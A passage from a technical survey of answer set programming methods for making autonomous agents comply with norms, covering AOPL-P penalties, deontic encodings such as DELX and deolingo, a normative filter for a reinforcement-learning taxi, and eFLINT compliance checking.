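The emergency plan looks slower than it needs to be. Driving at 45 mph on a 15-mph street already incurs Rule 1's maximum penalty of three points, so driving at 85 mph on those two roads would have added no points and saved 10 units. Tummala and Inclezan don't explain this. In another of their emergency plans, the car also drives at 45 mph on a 15-mph road but at 85 mph on a 25-mph one, so the encoding may cap the speed on the slowest roads.

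### Explaining a penalty to a user

A label like `r1(8,7,85,45)` is enough for a programmer but not for most users. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) turns penalties into English answers to "why" questions. The test case is a hospital rota with twenty policies, eighteen of them about individual nurses' preferences. A user asks why Zelda has 3 February off. The program adds a hard constraint that forbids that day off and solves the rota again. It finds a three-point penalty for ignoring Zelda's preference for Saturdays and gives this penalty as the reason.

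This works less well when the search is long. When a user asked why another nurse, Howard, did not have a certain day shift, the solver did not finish within five seconds, so the program stopped it and used the latest rota it had found. The explanation still included the claim that "all possible schedules" with Howard on that shift would violate policies, which an unfinished search cannot establish. Of twelve people surveyed, nine understood each explanation at first reading, but five wanted more information about the one for Howard's shift.

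Checking a fixed plan avoids this difficulty because it reports the penalties the plan incurs without having to show that every alternative is worse.

### What the running times measure

Tummala and Inclezan compared AOPL-P with the framework by Harders and Inclezan on the same machine. The rooms domain is a building of nine rooms with locked doors, one-way doors and sometimes a fire. The table gives the range of average times in seconds, over ten runs of each scenario:

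| Domain | Scenarios | Earlier framework | AOPL-P | AOPL-P, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 14 | 2.3–3.4 | 0.2–0.4 | No figure |
| Traffic, six speeds | 10 | 0.6–1.8 | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 |
| Traffic, eleven speeds | 3 | 0.6–1.2 | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 |

AOPL-P was faster in the rooms, probably because the earlier framework calculates percentages of compliant actions. AOPL-P was slower in traffic because it also searches for the best speed for each road. A route of six roads allows 46,656 combinations with six possible speeds and about 1.8 million with eleven. The solver does not try them all, but going from six speeds to eight still roughly doubled the time in most of the ten scenarios.

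The extra time is meant to produce better plans. The earlier framework counted only steps, so its car might drive at 5 mph on a 25-mph street. Tummala and Inclezan report that their agent stays close to the limit because it also minimises time. Their time units do not fully support this claim, since driving at 5 mph and driving at 25 mph both take 15 units.

These times are for finding an optimal plan. Tummala and Inclezan did not time a check on a plan that somebody else proposes. Corapi and colleagues found linear growth for such checks, so checking a four-step drive should take a small fraction of the times in the table.

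### Duties last one step

The improved version is faster because it ignores any rule whose action is physically impossible at that step. This also fixes a flaw in the encoding of rule 6, which obliges the car to stop at a location whenever pedestrians are crossing there, regardless of where the car is. Taken literally, the rule would penalise a car for not stopping at a crossing it is nowhere near.

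The repair could cause trouble in other cases, because an agent could escape any duty by first making it impossible to perform. For example, if an agent spends the last of its budget the day before a tax payment is due, it can't pay on the due date, so the duty to pay no longer applies and the solver derives no penalty. The encoder would have to leave the new condition out for duties like this one.

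Deadlines are awkward as well, because AOPL-P checks each duty afresh at every step. With one-hour steps, the statement `obl(notify) if aware, -notified` would penalise a company for every hour before it sent the notice. A notice at hour 60, which meets the GDPR's 72-hour limit, would already have incurred sixty penalties. The encoder needs an extra fluent that counts the hours:

```
r(72): obl(notify) if hours_since_aware(72), -notified
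```

The duty now arises only at the last permitted hour, and only if the notice has not gone out. Meyer and Inclezan (2021) had already pointed out in *APIA* that AOPL does not define compliance with obligations over a whole trajectory.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, include a deadline in each norm, along with its type (obligation or prohibition), the action that triggers it, the action it concerns and the cost of violating it. In their disaster-relief example, detecting poison in the water creates a duty to stop distributing the water within two time units, with a cost of 10 if the agent fails. They assume that every deadline passes before the plan ends, so no duty is still pending at the end. Few real plans would satisfy that assumption, and the 40-hour plan in the GDPR example does not.

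### Should a breach have a price?

Tummala and Inclezan give emergencies as one of two reasons for assigning penalty points to violations. If an agent on a rescue mission can't reach its goal lawfully, it should at least choose the least serious violations. Points let it distinguish between plans that the "risky" mode of the earlier framework compared only by number of steps. That mode treated driving past crossing pedestrians as no worse than entering a no-entry street when the routes were equally long.

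The other reason is simulation. People sometimes break rules, and many who do try to keep their penalties low. An agent that does the same can show policymakers how people might respond to a rule. In the traffic policy, for example, points for speeding stop rising at 20 mph over the limit, so a driver who has reached that speed has no reason to slow down, and a simulated driver would exploit this.

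The objection is that a sum of points doesn't distinguish a penalty from a fee. A driver who pays a parking fine has done something wrong, whereas one who pays to park has not, even if the amounts are equal. The sum also makes different wrongs interchangeable, so that three minor speeding offences count as much as running a red light. Such a system would suit O'Keefe and colleagues' "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when doing so serves their principals.

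The objection applies best to Shams and colleagues' agents. They value a plan by adding up the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting a penalty for each norm it violates. In their example, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp 18. The penalty is 5 for building a shelter too soon after an earth tremor and 10 for failing to stop the water. If achieving both goals required violating both norms, the plan that did so would score 28 and beat a lawful plan that only ran the hospital. The paper defends this by arguing that treating norms as hard constraints, although it guarantees compliance, greatly restricts the agent's autonomy, but restricting autonomy is the purpose of a gate.

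AOPL-P puts time and penalty points on separate priority levels, so an agent cannot trade one against the other. A non-emergency agent will not accept even one point to save any amount of time, while an emergency agent will accept any number of points to save one time unit. In both modes, reaching the destination is required, as is usual in ASP planning, but the traffic rules are only weak constraints. Even a non-emergency agent will therefore break the rules if no compliant plan exists. A gate needs the opposite arrangement, where the rules are required and the agent abandons the goal if it cannot reach it without breaking them.

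Tummala and Inclezan do make some rules absolute. They suggest raising the penalty for ignoring pedestrians or a stopped school bus to 50 points, and adding a hard constraint against any penalty that high:

```
:- add_penalty(R,H,T), high_penalty(H).
```

In a scenario where pedestrians are crossing at location 5, the car stops for them even in emergency mode, while the earlier framework's risky agent drives on. This answers part of the objection, since saving time cannot justify those violations, but the constraint covers only rules that somebody has marked as dangerous. In the same plan, the car approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a 25-mph street and leaves it at 45 mph on a 15-mph one, incurring only the ordinary penalties. If every plan breaks a marked rule, the constraint rules out all of them. For such dilemmas, the article suggests replacing the hard constraint with a weak one at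 the highest priority.

An encoder can handle many emergencies with exceptions instead of penalties. In the rooms domain, one rule normally forbids entering a burning room, and another allows it for an agent with protective equipment. If a traffic code exempts ambulances from speed limits, an encoder can write that exception in the same way, and the ambulance's plan then breaks no rule. Penalties are useful mainly for emergencies that the code's drafters did not foresee.

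Someone also has to decide when there is an emergency, because declaring one in AOPL-P takes a single fact and demotes almost every traffic rule to a tie-breaker. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, leave the decision to a human controller, who can switch a mining robot between safe, normal and risky modes while it works. This keeps the choice to break rules with a person, as long as the agent cannot change the mode itself. The robot needs fourteen actions to collect three ores in safe mode and seven in risky mode. The program judges each past action by the mode in force when the robot took it. Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, raised the possibility of disabling an agent automatically once its penalties reach a maximum, much as drivers can lose their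 licence.

A gate can refuse any step for which the solver derives `add_penalty`, regardless of how many points the penalty carries. It can then use the rule's label to tell the agent or its user why.

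## A taxi agent filtered by deontic answer set programming

In the traffic policy, breaking a rule adds penalty points but creates no new duty. Some duties do arise from a breach, such as the GDPR's requirement to give reasons for a late notice. Standard deontic logic gives absurd results for these contrary-to-duty obligations. Researchers have found several ways to handle them in ASP. One is the tool deolingo, which a filter uses to limit the moves of a simulated taxi.

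### The forbidden fence

The usual test case is a set of rules for cottages that Prakken and Sergot devised in the 1990s:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Suppose that the owner of an inland cottage puts up a fence. Most people would conclude that the fence should not be there and that, since it is, it should at least be white. Standard deontic logic cannot accommodate both conclusions. One of its principles is that if p logically implies q, an obligation to do p implies an obligation to do q. Another, called axiom D, is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The contradiction then takes four steps:

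- Rule 1 forbids a fence.
- There is a fence, so rule 2 makes a white fence obligatory.
- A white fence is a fence, so a fence is obligatory.
- A fence is now both obligatory and forbidden, which axiom D rules out.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so the logic makes every action obligatory, including painting the fence black.

Rule 3 is a problem for a different reason. In standard deontic logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion, so finding out that the cottage is by the sea cannot lift the prohibition. ASP handles this easily with default negation. Hatschka and colleagues point out that treating rule 2 the same way, as an exception that permits white fences, weakens the original prohibition, because a white fence is still forbidden, even if it is better than one of another colour. With that exception, if a further rule fined anyone with a forbidden fence, the owner of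 a white one would escape the fine. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, discuss this as the "drowning problem": the exception removes the prohibition, so there is no violation to trigger the fine.

### Obligations as atoms

Their own logic, DELX, is the basis of deolingo. For every ordinary atom, such as `fence`, DELX adds one atom for its being obligatory and another for its being forbidden. These are independent of the facts, so a fence can be forbidden and exist. In plain ASP, the cottage rules become:

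```
forbidden(fence)  :- not -forbidden(fence).
-forbidden(fence) :- holds(sea).
obligatory(white) :- forbidden(fence), holds(fence).

% A white fence is a fence.
holds(fence)      :- holds(white).
obligatory(fence) :- obligatory(white).

% The weaker version of axiom D.
:- obligatory(P), forbidden(P), not holds(P), not -holds(P).
```

The last line discards an answer set in which the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden, but only while the program has no information about whether that thing is the case. Once the program has that information, one of the two norms has been violated. The owner has violated the prohibition if the fence exists, and the obligation if there is definitely no fence. So in DELX an obligation and a prohibition of the same act can coexist only after a violation. They are allowed to coexist then because contradictory norms are a problem for somebody who still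 has to choose, and the owner has already chosen.

With the fact `holds(fence)`, the program has one answer set. In it, a fence is forbidden, but a white fence is obligatory, which implies that a fence is obligatory too. The prohibition remains in the answer set, so a rule about fines can refer to it. If we add `holds(sea)`, the fence becomes permitted and its colour no longer matters.

If rule 3 required a fence by the sea and rule 1 allowed no exceptions, a seaside owner who had built nothing yet would face a dilemma, and the program would have no answer set. Adding the fact that there is a fence, or the fact that there is none, restores an answer set, which contains at least one violation. A check that assumes a planned action and then looks for violations would therefore report a violation for each option but miss the conflict between the norms. To find conflicts, the author of a rulebook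 has to run it without assuming any action.

In a long rulebook, the message "UNSATISFIABLE" does little to help users find the conflict. Cabalar and Moar therefore added a `--weak` option that turns the last line of the program into a weak constraint. The solver then returns an answer set with an extra atom that identifies what is both obligatory and forbidden.

### Penalties and lapsing constraints

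Hatschka and colleagues encode norms as weak constraints. Their program guesses whether each action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent performs it. Hard constraints require the agent to perform whatever is obligatory and avoid whatever is forbidden. Each norm adds a penalty if the corresponding obligation or prohibition is missing from the answer set.

When the fence is already up, no answer set can contain the prohibition, so the solver leaves it out and incurs the penalty, which is the only sign of the breach. Exceptions are also more awkward to write. The prohibition is absent both when the owner has violated it and when it never applied, so the encoder has to repeat the seaside exception in the rule about white fences.

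Weak constraints are better suited to conflicts between duties. In one of the paper's examples, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. Putting the hospital trip on a higher priority level resolves the conflict. If several minor duties together should count as much as a major one, the person encoding the norms can put them all on the same level and give the major duty the combined weight of the minor ones. However, using levels and weights makes all norms comparable, and Hatschka and colleagues accept that some rulebooks may contain duties that nobody can rank.

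Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, take the opposite approach to violations. They treat an obligation as a constraint on acceptable answer sets and drop it once somebody has violated it, which they think is what a person would do. One of their examples has the same structure as the fence. There should be no dogs, but if there are dogs, there should be a warning sign:

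```
dog :- not -dog, not dog.
:- dog, not warning_sign.
```

The first line derives `dog` from the absence of `dog`, which is impossible, so it works as a constraint that requires `-dog`. If a separate fact establishes that there is a dog, the condition `not dog` fails, the line has no effect, and the prohibition lapses. The second line still requires the sign, so the answer set contains the dog and the sign but nothing to show that the dog was prohibited.

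Like Kowalski's integrity constraints, this encoding is better suited to a program that decides what to do than to one that reports breaches. Gupta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach needs no concept of violation. It also lets whoever encodes a norm list the grounds on which an obligation lapses. In their example of a borrowed car, a crash excuses the borrower from returning it. If the borrower simply keeps the car, none of the listed grounds applies and the program has no answer set.

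The table applies the three encodings to an inland cottage, with one penalty point for each norm:

| Fence | DELX | Weak constraints | Lapsing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No violation | No points | Accepted |
| White | Prohibition violated | 1 point | Accepted, breach not recorded |
| Brown | Prohibition violated, duty about colour unfulfilled | 2 points | No answer set |

Of the three, only DELX has an answer set that identifies the broken norms. Counting these norms also gives a sensible ranking, with no fence best and a brown fence worst.

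### From Pac-Man to the taxi

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries out actions and learns from rewards and punishments which action is likely to earn the most reward in each situation. Punishing it for breaking rules during training does not guarantee that it will follow them, and it may need retraining if a rule changes. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues therefore put the rules in a separate module in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. At each step, this supervisor removes the actions that break a norm from the list of possible actions, and the trained agent chooses from the rest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil". The researchers tested it on a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, although eating one earns 200 points.

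The original supervisor used a theorem prover for another logic of norms. When Hatschka and colleagues replaced it with their ASP encoding, the average number of ghosts eaten per game fell from about 0.04 to 0.03, and the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. Neither version reached zero, partly because two edible ghosts can corner Pac-Man so that every move may mean eating one.

The supervisor needed a good way to compare actions that all break some norm. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) proposed counting the violations, which also allowed for contrary-to-duty obligations. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) combined this count with deolingo and added explanations for users.

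Their module works in four steps:

1. The agent sends its current state and the actions available there.
2. For each action, a component called the labeller lists the facts that would be true if the agent took it. A knowledge base adds general facts, such as where a move north leads.
3. deolingo combines these facts with the norms and computes an answer set for each action.
4. The filter counts the violations in each answer set and returns only the actions with the fewest.

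If `Ans(a)` is the answer set for action a, the count is:

```
Viol(a) =  number of p with O(p) in Ans(a) and p not in Ans(a)
         + number of p with F(p) in Ans(a) and p in Ans(a)
```

`O(p)` means that p is obligatory, and `F(p)` means that p is forbidden. The first line counts every unfulfilled obligation as a violation, although DELX can distinguish the two. An obligation that takes ten steps to fulfill therefore produces a violation at each step before the last.

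The module can also run during training, when it lets the agent choose any action but penalizes those the filter would have removed.

### Norms for a hurricane

The taxi drives through a small maze, picks up a passenger and earns a reward for a correct drop-off. In Neufeld and van Berkel's version, rain can turn into a hurricane. The map has a shelter and a home, and the home may be at risk of flooding. In deolingo's notation, the norms are:

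```
% What counts as what.
emergency :- hurricane.
atSafety  :- atShelter.
atSafety  :- atHome, not floodrisk.

% Safety.
&obligatory{atSafety} :- emergency.
&obligatory{toward(atSafety)} :-
    &non_fulfilled_obligation{atSafety}.

% Duty to the passenger.
&default_obligation{atDestination} :- hasPassenger.
&obligatory{toward(atDestination)} :-
    &non_fulfilled_obligation{atDestination}.

% An emergency suspends the duty to the passenger.
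&permitted{-atDestination} :- emergency.
```

Each obligation to be somewhere comes with a contrary-to-duty obligation to head there. Without the second obligation, the filter could not tell a taxi driving to the shelter from one driving away, since neither is at the shelter. The duty to the passenger is a default obligation, so the permission in the last line cancels it during a hurricane. Because `floodrisk` is under default negation, the taxi may shelter in a home that nobody has checked for flooding.

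### Why the taxi went west

To show how the explanations work, Neufeld and van Berkel remove the permission in the last line, so that safety and the duty to the passenger conflict. A passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi goes west, and the passenger wants to know why. The counts for the two directions are equal:

| Obligation | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled |
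| Head for a safe place | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| Be at the destination | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| Head for the destination | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Violations | 3 | 3 |

An encoder can attach a comment in English to each rule, such as "Agent must be at a safe place because of emergency". A program called xclingo follows the derivation of a conclusion and prints the comments of the rules used along the way, as a tree. For the move west, the branch about safety runs as follows:

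- There is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency.
- In an emergency the taxi must be at a safe place, and it is not.
- It must therefore head for one.
- It is heading for the shelter, so it fulfils this obligation.

A similar branch shows that the taxi has a passenger, is not at the destination and is not heading there.

West, east and north tie with three violations each. When tied actions each break at least one norm, the module can compare the values behind the broken norms. Here the user has ranked safety above duty, so the module rejects east and north, which serve duty but oppose safety. It keeps west, which serves safety but opposes duty.

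The paper's sample rule for this step is cruder than the explanation. Under the rule, an action opposes safety if it leaves the taxi somewhere unsafe, so moving west would also oppose safety until the taxi reaches the shelter. The full program presumably takes the direction of travel into account.

If the permission is put back, the agent does not need to rank values. The hurricane then suspends both obligations about the destination, and the agent chooses west because it has one violation rather than two. This exception leads to the same move as the ranking of values, but it covers only this conflict. The ranking can also settle conflicts that the encoder did not foresee, provided that the violation counts are equal.

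The passenger gets a complete explanation because the filter left only one action. If it had left two, the trained agent would have chosen between them by expected reward, and the trace would not show why it chose that one.

### Fewer violations, fewer deliveries

Neufeld and van Berkel trained a taxi for two million steps and then measured its behaviour over 100 episodes without the module and with it. The norms included the permission for emergencies. The last four rows give average violations per episode:

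| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading for a safe place | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading for the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

Total violations fell from about 20 to 14 per episode. The filter eliminated failures to head for safety, which the taxi can always avoid by choosing the right direction. It could not eliminate failures to be at a safe place, because a taxi caught on the road needs several steps to reach the shelter, and each step counts as a violation.

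Deliveries fell because the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place for so long that the episode's time limit ran out before it could pick up or drop off its passenger. This is partly what the norms require, since a human driver should also stay in the shelter during a hurricane. But it also results from how the module works. Neufeld had already noted that an agent cannot plan around norms that a separate supervisor applies, and that its learned behaviour is no longer optimal once the supervisor intervenes. The taxi had learned fast routes to the destination but had no reason to learn, for example, to stay near the shelter when it starts to rain.

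Failures to be at the destination rose from 2.66 to 6.24, even though the filtered taxi never failed to head there when it was supposed to. Neufeld and van Berkel do not discuss this increase, but the likely cause is the permission, which lifts the duty to be at the destination during a hurricane. The unfiltered taxi carries passengers through hurricanes, and those steps add no violations. The filtered taxi shelters first and makes more of the journey in calm weather, when every step before arrival counts as a violation. Detours to the shelter also make some journeys longer. The increase therefore does not mean that the taxi became more careless about its passengers, although the drop in deliveries did leave many of them stranded.

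Counting unfinished duties as violations could do more harm if the labeller included having the passenger on board in the facts for the action "pick up". Picking up a passenger in calm weather would then create a duty to be at the destination. The taxi cannot fulfil that duty immediately, so the action would score worse than driving past, and the filter would block every such pick-up. Since the taxi still delivered 55% of its passengers, the labeller presumably records whether a passenger was on board before the action.

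The experiment covers only one simulated maze. The paper gives no running times and no results for an agent trained with the module's punishments, although such training had improved performance considerably in earlier work.

### Ranking is not refusing

The filter always returns at least one action, because some action always has the lowest count. This is sensible in a maze or a game, where the agent has to do something, but it can be dangerous when the filter is used to approve or block actions. For example, if an office assistant's only options were to pay one unapproved invoice or two, the filter would approve paying one.

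Adding "do nothing" to the list of actions works better than refusing every action that violates a norm. Doing nothing breaks no rule about invoices, so the filter ranks it above both payments and in effect refuses them. On the road in a hurricane, doing nothing breaks two norms and driving to the shelter breaks one, so the taxi drives to the shelter. Refusing every violation would stop it from driving there, because a taxi on the road in a hurricane violates the duty to be at a safe place whatever it does.

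This still fails when, for example, a tax payment is due today but lacks the manager's approval. Paying breaks clause 3 and not paying breaks the duty to pay, so each option has one violation and the filter allows both. To block unapproved payments in all circumstances, the company needs a separate rule that removes them before the filter counts violations.

### One violation is not always better than two

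The filter selects the action that violates the fewest norms and uses the ranking of values only to break ties. It therefore selects an action that endangers a passenger's life and breaks one norm over an action that breaks two minor ones.

The journey west shows how fragile this is. West and east tied because safety and duty each had two norms. If duty had a third norm, such as an obligation to follow the route the passenger chose, going west would break four norms and going east three. The filter would then send the taxi east into the hurricane without comparing the values, even though the user had ranked safety first. Splitting one norm into two could have the same effect, so the outcome depends on how finely the encoder divided the rules.

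Penalty points like those in AOPL-P would let serious violations count for more, but enough minor violations could still outweigh a serious one. If the encoder instead puts the safety norms on a higher priority level, the taxi goes west no matter how many duties to the passenger the rulebook contains.

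## eFLINT on the Clingo solver: checking scenarios and searching for breaches

The taxi's norms cover what it must do in each situation, but not to whom it owes a duty or who could release it from that duty. Contracts and data protection rules depend on both. In *eFLINT* (2020), van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues introduced a language for encoding an interpretation of a law, contract or policy as facts, acts and duties. In *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (2025), Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen translated eFLINT into clingo's input language. A user can then check a given sequence of acts for violations or have the solver search for a sequence that contains one.

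### Acts that change the norms

eFLINT follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed legal positions as relations between two parties. If one party has a duty, another has a claim to its performance. If one party has a power, it can change another's legal position, for example by giving consent or signing an order. In eFLINT, a power is an act whose effects create or end permissions, duties or other facts.

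The 2020 paper's example is a child who asks a parent for help with homework. The request creates a duty for the parent to help, and helping ends that duty. In the sample scenario, Bob asks Alice for help, the homework falls due, and Alice helps afterwards. Both acts are permitted, but Alice violates her duty when the deadline passes. Van Binsbergen and colleagues test separately whether each act was permitted at the time and whether anybody violated a duty, because a scenario can pass either test and fail the other.

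An eFLINT duty is a fact that stays in force until an act ends it, whereas the program recomputes AOPL's labels at every step.

Labels also leave open whether a forbidden act is void or merely improper. In eFLINT, as in the earlier language InstAL, a forbidden act is a violation but still takes effect. This has been the default since eFLINT's third version, as van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) explain in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*. So if a manager breaks the rules by approving their own expense claim, the claim still counts as approved, and an assistant that pays it breaks no rule. To make such an approval void, the person encoding the rules has to add a condition to the act's effects.

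eFLINT has no counterpart to AOPL's underspecified actions. It treats any act that nothing permits as forbidden, which would rule out most of what an agent does. Later versions avoid this with physical actions, which are permitted unless they count as a forbidden act. In the retrospective's auction example, raising a hand is a physical action that counts as placing a bid. For an AI agent, calling an email tool would be a physical action that counts as giving somebody formal notice. The clingo version does not yet make this distinction.

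### Bob and the X-rays

In the main example of Esterhuyse and colleagues, anybody who accesses a dataset must notify each of its controllers within ten time steps. If nobody else controls the dataset, the administrator does. The duty takes four lines:

```
Duty must_notify
  Holder user   Claimant controller
  Related to access, deadline
  Violated when Holds(elapsed(deadline))
```

Amy controls a set of X-rays, and Bob accesses it at instant 9. The interpreter prints what each step of the scenario adds. It marks the access `ENABLED`, meaning it was permitted, and lists a duty for Bob to notify Amy with a deadline of 19. It also lists a new act, sending the notice, because the duty permits Bob to do so.

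Bob's notice ends the duty. If the fact `elapsed(19)` arrives first, the duty is violated and stays violated until he gives notice. The specification has no clock, so someone has to supply that fact. In the 2020 design, the interpreter sends a message to both parties when an act creates a duty, and the claimant can then start a timer and report when it runs out. This catches omissions, which a gate can't do, as long as the claimant sets the timer.

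The permission to notify disappears along with the duty, so an encoder who meant only to require one notice has also forbidden a second by accident. If Bob sent Amy another notice about the same access, the check would report an unpermitted act.

### Does the administrator keep control?

The original interpreter also gave Bob a duty to notify the administrator. It could infer from the absence of another controller that the administrator was in charge, and then keep that conclusion after Amy took over. Renaming the type `user` to `agent` reversed the answer, because the names affected the order in which it evaluated the rules.

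The translation numbers the states, as the invoice plan did, and puts the number into every rule. In simplified form, the rules for default control become:

```
holds(other(D),T) :- holds(controls(U,D),T), U != admin.
holds(controls(admin,D),T) :- holds(dataset(D),T),
                              not holds(other(D),T).
```

Facts that an act creates persist by inertia, but the solver works out derived facts, such as the administrator's control, separately for each state. The administrator loses control of the X-rays in the state where Amy gains it, and regains it if Amy gives it up. Bob therefore has to notify only Amy.

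Two more rules, again simplified, produce the violation atoms:

```
act_violation(A,T)  :- occ(A,T), not enabled(A,T).
duty_violation(D,T) :- enabled(D,T), breached(D,T).
```

An act is enabled if it is permitted, and a duty is enabled if it is in force. A duty is `breached` if its `Violated when` condition is true.

Esterhuyse and colleagues ran both interpreters on 108 pairs of specification and scenario. The pairs used 43 specifications, including one based on a real Dutch data-sharing agreement. The results differed only where a conclusion depended on the absence of a fact. Such tests compare two programs, so they don't show whether a specification is a correct interpretation of the agreement.

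Some of the specifications that caused disagreement are themselves faulty. If a rule makes p true whenever p is absent, the original interpreter derives p, whereas the new one finds no answer set. If one rule derives a from the absence of b and another derives b from the absence of a, the original interpreter picks one and the new one returns both possibilities. A gate built on the new interpreter has to handle these results. When there is no answer set, there are no violation atoms, so a gate that checked only for violation atoms would approve the plan.

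### Searching for a breach

The check on Bob's access concerns a single scenario. A rule-writer may also want to know about scenarios that nobody has thought of. The solver can look for these by choosing the acts itself:

```
{ occ(A,T) : act(A), enabled(A,T) } = 1 :- time(T), time(T+1).
breach :- duty_violation(D,T).
:- not breach.
```

The first line picks one permitted act at every step. The last line discards all runs in which nobody violates a duty. Any remaining answer set is a counterexample to the claim that people who perform only permitted acts never violate a duty.

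Esterhuyse and colleagues tested this claim on the dataset rules, with three datasets, a controller for each, and runs of up to 1,000 states. The solver found no counterexample, but no act in the model moved time forward, so no deadline could pass. Once they added a rule that marks one instant as elapsed in each state, the solver found counterexamples. In one, Dan accesses the X-rays and violates the duty to inform Amy at instant 11.

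A gate that refused only unpermitted acts would have allowed everything Dan did. If the company learns this before it deploys an agent, it can add a timer. The rules aren't necessarily faulty, since people can miss any deadline by attending to something else. A duty that nobody could fulfil would be more worrying, for example if sending the notice required a permission that Dan lacked.

A second search can distinguish the two. The rule-writer enters Dan's access as a fact, replaces the last line with `:- breach.` and makes the runs long enough to pass the deadline. Any answer set then shows a way for Dan to comply. If there is none, the access itself led to a breach in every run the search covered.

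The same change also lets the checker work as a planner. The retrospective suggests using it this way in Brane, a system that distributes data-processing tasks and currently finds compliant plans by trial and error.

### How far to trust an empty search

A counterexample is conclusive about the encoding because anybody can replay it step by step. Finding none is much weaker evidence. The search covers only runs up to the chosen length, so a limit of ten states would have missed Dan's breach. It also covers only the users and datasets in the model, so a model with three users will not reveal a conflict between duties that arises only among four. Van Binsbergen and colleagues note that this kind of search, known as bounded model checking, needs finite lists of users and datasets and has to treat anything unrecorded as false.

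The search can also leave out behaviour by accident, as it did with the clock. The choice rule above requires somebody to act at every step, so in a rulebook where the permitted acts can run out, it would exclude runs in which everybody waits. Those runs matter because waiting is an obvious way to miss a deadline. Changing `= 1` to `<= 1` allows steps in which nobody acts.

The limit on length can sometimes be removed. If a model has finitely many states, every reachable state can be reached by a run that never repeats a state. If a search of all such runs finds no breach, the model contains none. *Achieving completeness in the verification of action theories by Bounded Model Checking* (Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré, 2015) pursues this aim in ASP by constructing a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs, during the search for a counterexample.

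The dataset rules would need rewriting first, because the added clock makes each elapsed instant a new fact and so no state recurs. Replacing the timestamps with a countdown from ten for each duty would keep the deadlines and make the number of states finite.

### Checking every branch of a procedure

A plan may branch, so that what the agent does at step 5 depends on what it finds at step 4. Checking one scenario covers only one branch, while the search above covers everything the rules permit, including much that the agent would never do. An intermediate approach is to check every way a given procedure can unfold, as D'Aprile, Giordano and colleagues (2011) do for business processes in *Verifying Compliance of Business Processes with Temporal Answer Sets*.

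The example is an investment firm that sells financial products. The firm profiles a client, provides information about its services, takes a signed order and verifies it. If the firm confirms the order, it sends the contract; otherwise, it modifies the order. The client may also withdraw. The firm is subject to two norms. It must inform the client before the client signs anything, and it must provide a copy of the contract once the client has signed an order.

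The second norm becomes a commitment, much like an eFLINT duty. Signing the order creates the commitment, and sending the contract discharges it. The process complies if, in every execution, the firm eventually fulfils each commitment or the commitment is cancelled. "Eventually" is an operator of temporal logic, which D'Aprile and colleagues combine with ASP. If a client withdraws, the firm should no longer owe them a contract. If the norm were just the formula "the firm eventually sends the contract", the firm would still have to send one after a withdrawal.

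The first norm becomes a formula about the order of events. The solver searches all executions for one that makes this formula false or leaves a commitment unfulfilled. Imposing the formula as a hard constraint would hide any breaches, because the solver would discard the executions that contain them. The search finds no such violations in the investment firm's process.

This suits an agent whose plan contains conditions, since the company can approve the whole plan without knowing which branch the agent will take. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so a firm that sends the contract a year late has still fulfilled its commitment. *Business process verification with constraint temporal answer set programming* (Giordano, Martelli and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach to conditions on numeric data, which would cover a rule that applies only to orders above a certain amount.

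The 2011 paper handles exceptions by letting one rule block another through default negation, as AOPL-P does with `ab`. eFLINT has no built-in way to rank conflicting norms, which the retrospective lists as a limitation. Speed is harder to compare because D'Aprile and colleagues gave no running times and were still testing how well their method scaled.

### eFLINT in use

A Dutch platform for exchanging datasets uses the clingo version of eFLINT. The platform was released in October 2025 as part of a programme that the infrastructure ministry manages. The company Abykys maintains the component that checks transactions against the platform's rules and parts of the GDPR. The GDPR checks focus on whether the parties have agreed on a lawful purpose for processing the data.

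The specification had 1,543 lines in April 2026. Van Binsbergen and colleagues timed four of the company's test scenarios. The clingo version took 0.4 seconds on an empty scenario and 3.7 seconds on the most complex one, which had 49 statements. The original interpreter took 19.5 seconds on the most complex scenario. In artificial tests, the clingo version was usually at least twice as fast as the original, and 25 times as fast on the longest chain of derivations, but it was slower at listing prime numbers.

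A wait of almost four seconds is acceptable before a company hands over a dataset, but an AI agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task. Each run of the clingo version also needs the whole specification and scenario again. If the running time rises evenly from 0.4 to 3.7 seconds, rerunning the check after each of 49 statements would take about 100 seconds.

The original interpreter is slower but can detect missing facts. An encoder can declare a type of fact "open", and if a check depends on an open fact that nobody has supplied, the interpreter stops and prompts for it. In the GDPR example, this would have revealed that nobody had assessed the risk, without the extra `unassessed` rule. The clingo version lacks this feature and treats the missing fact as false.

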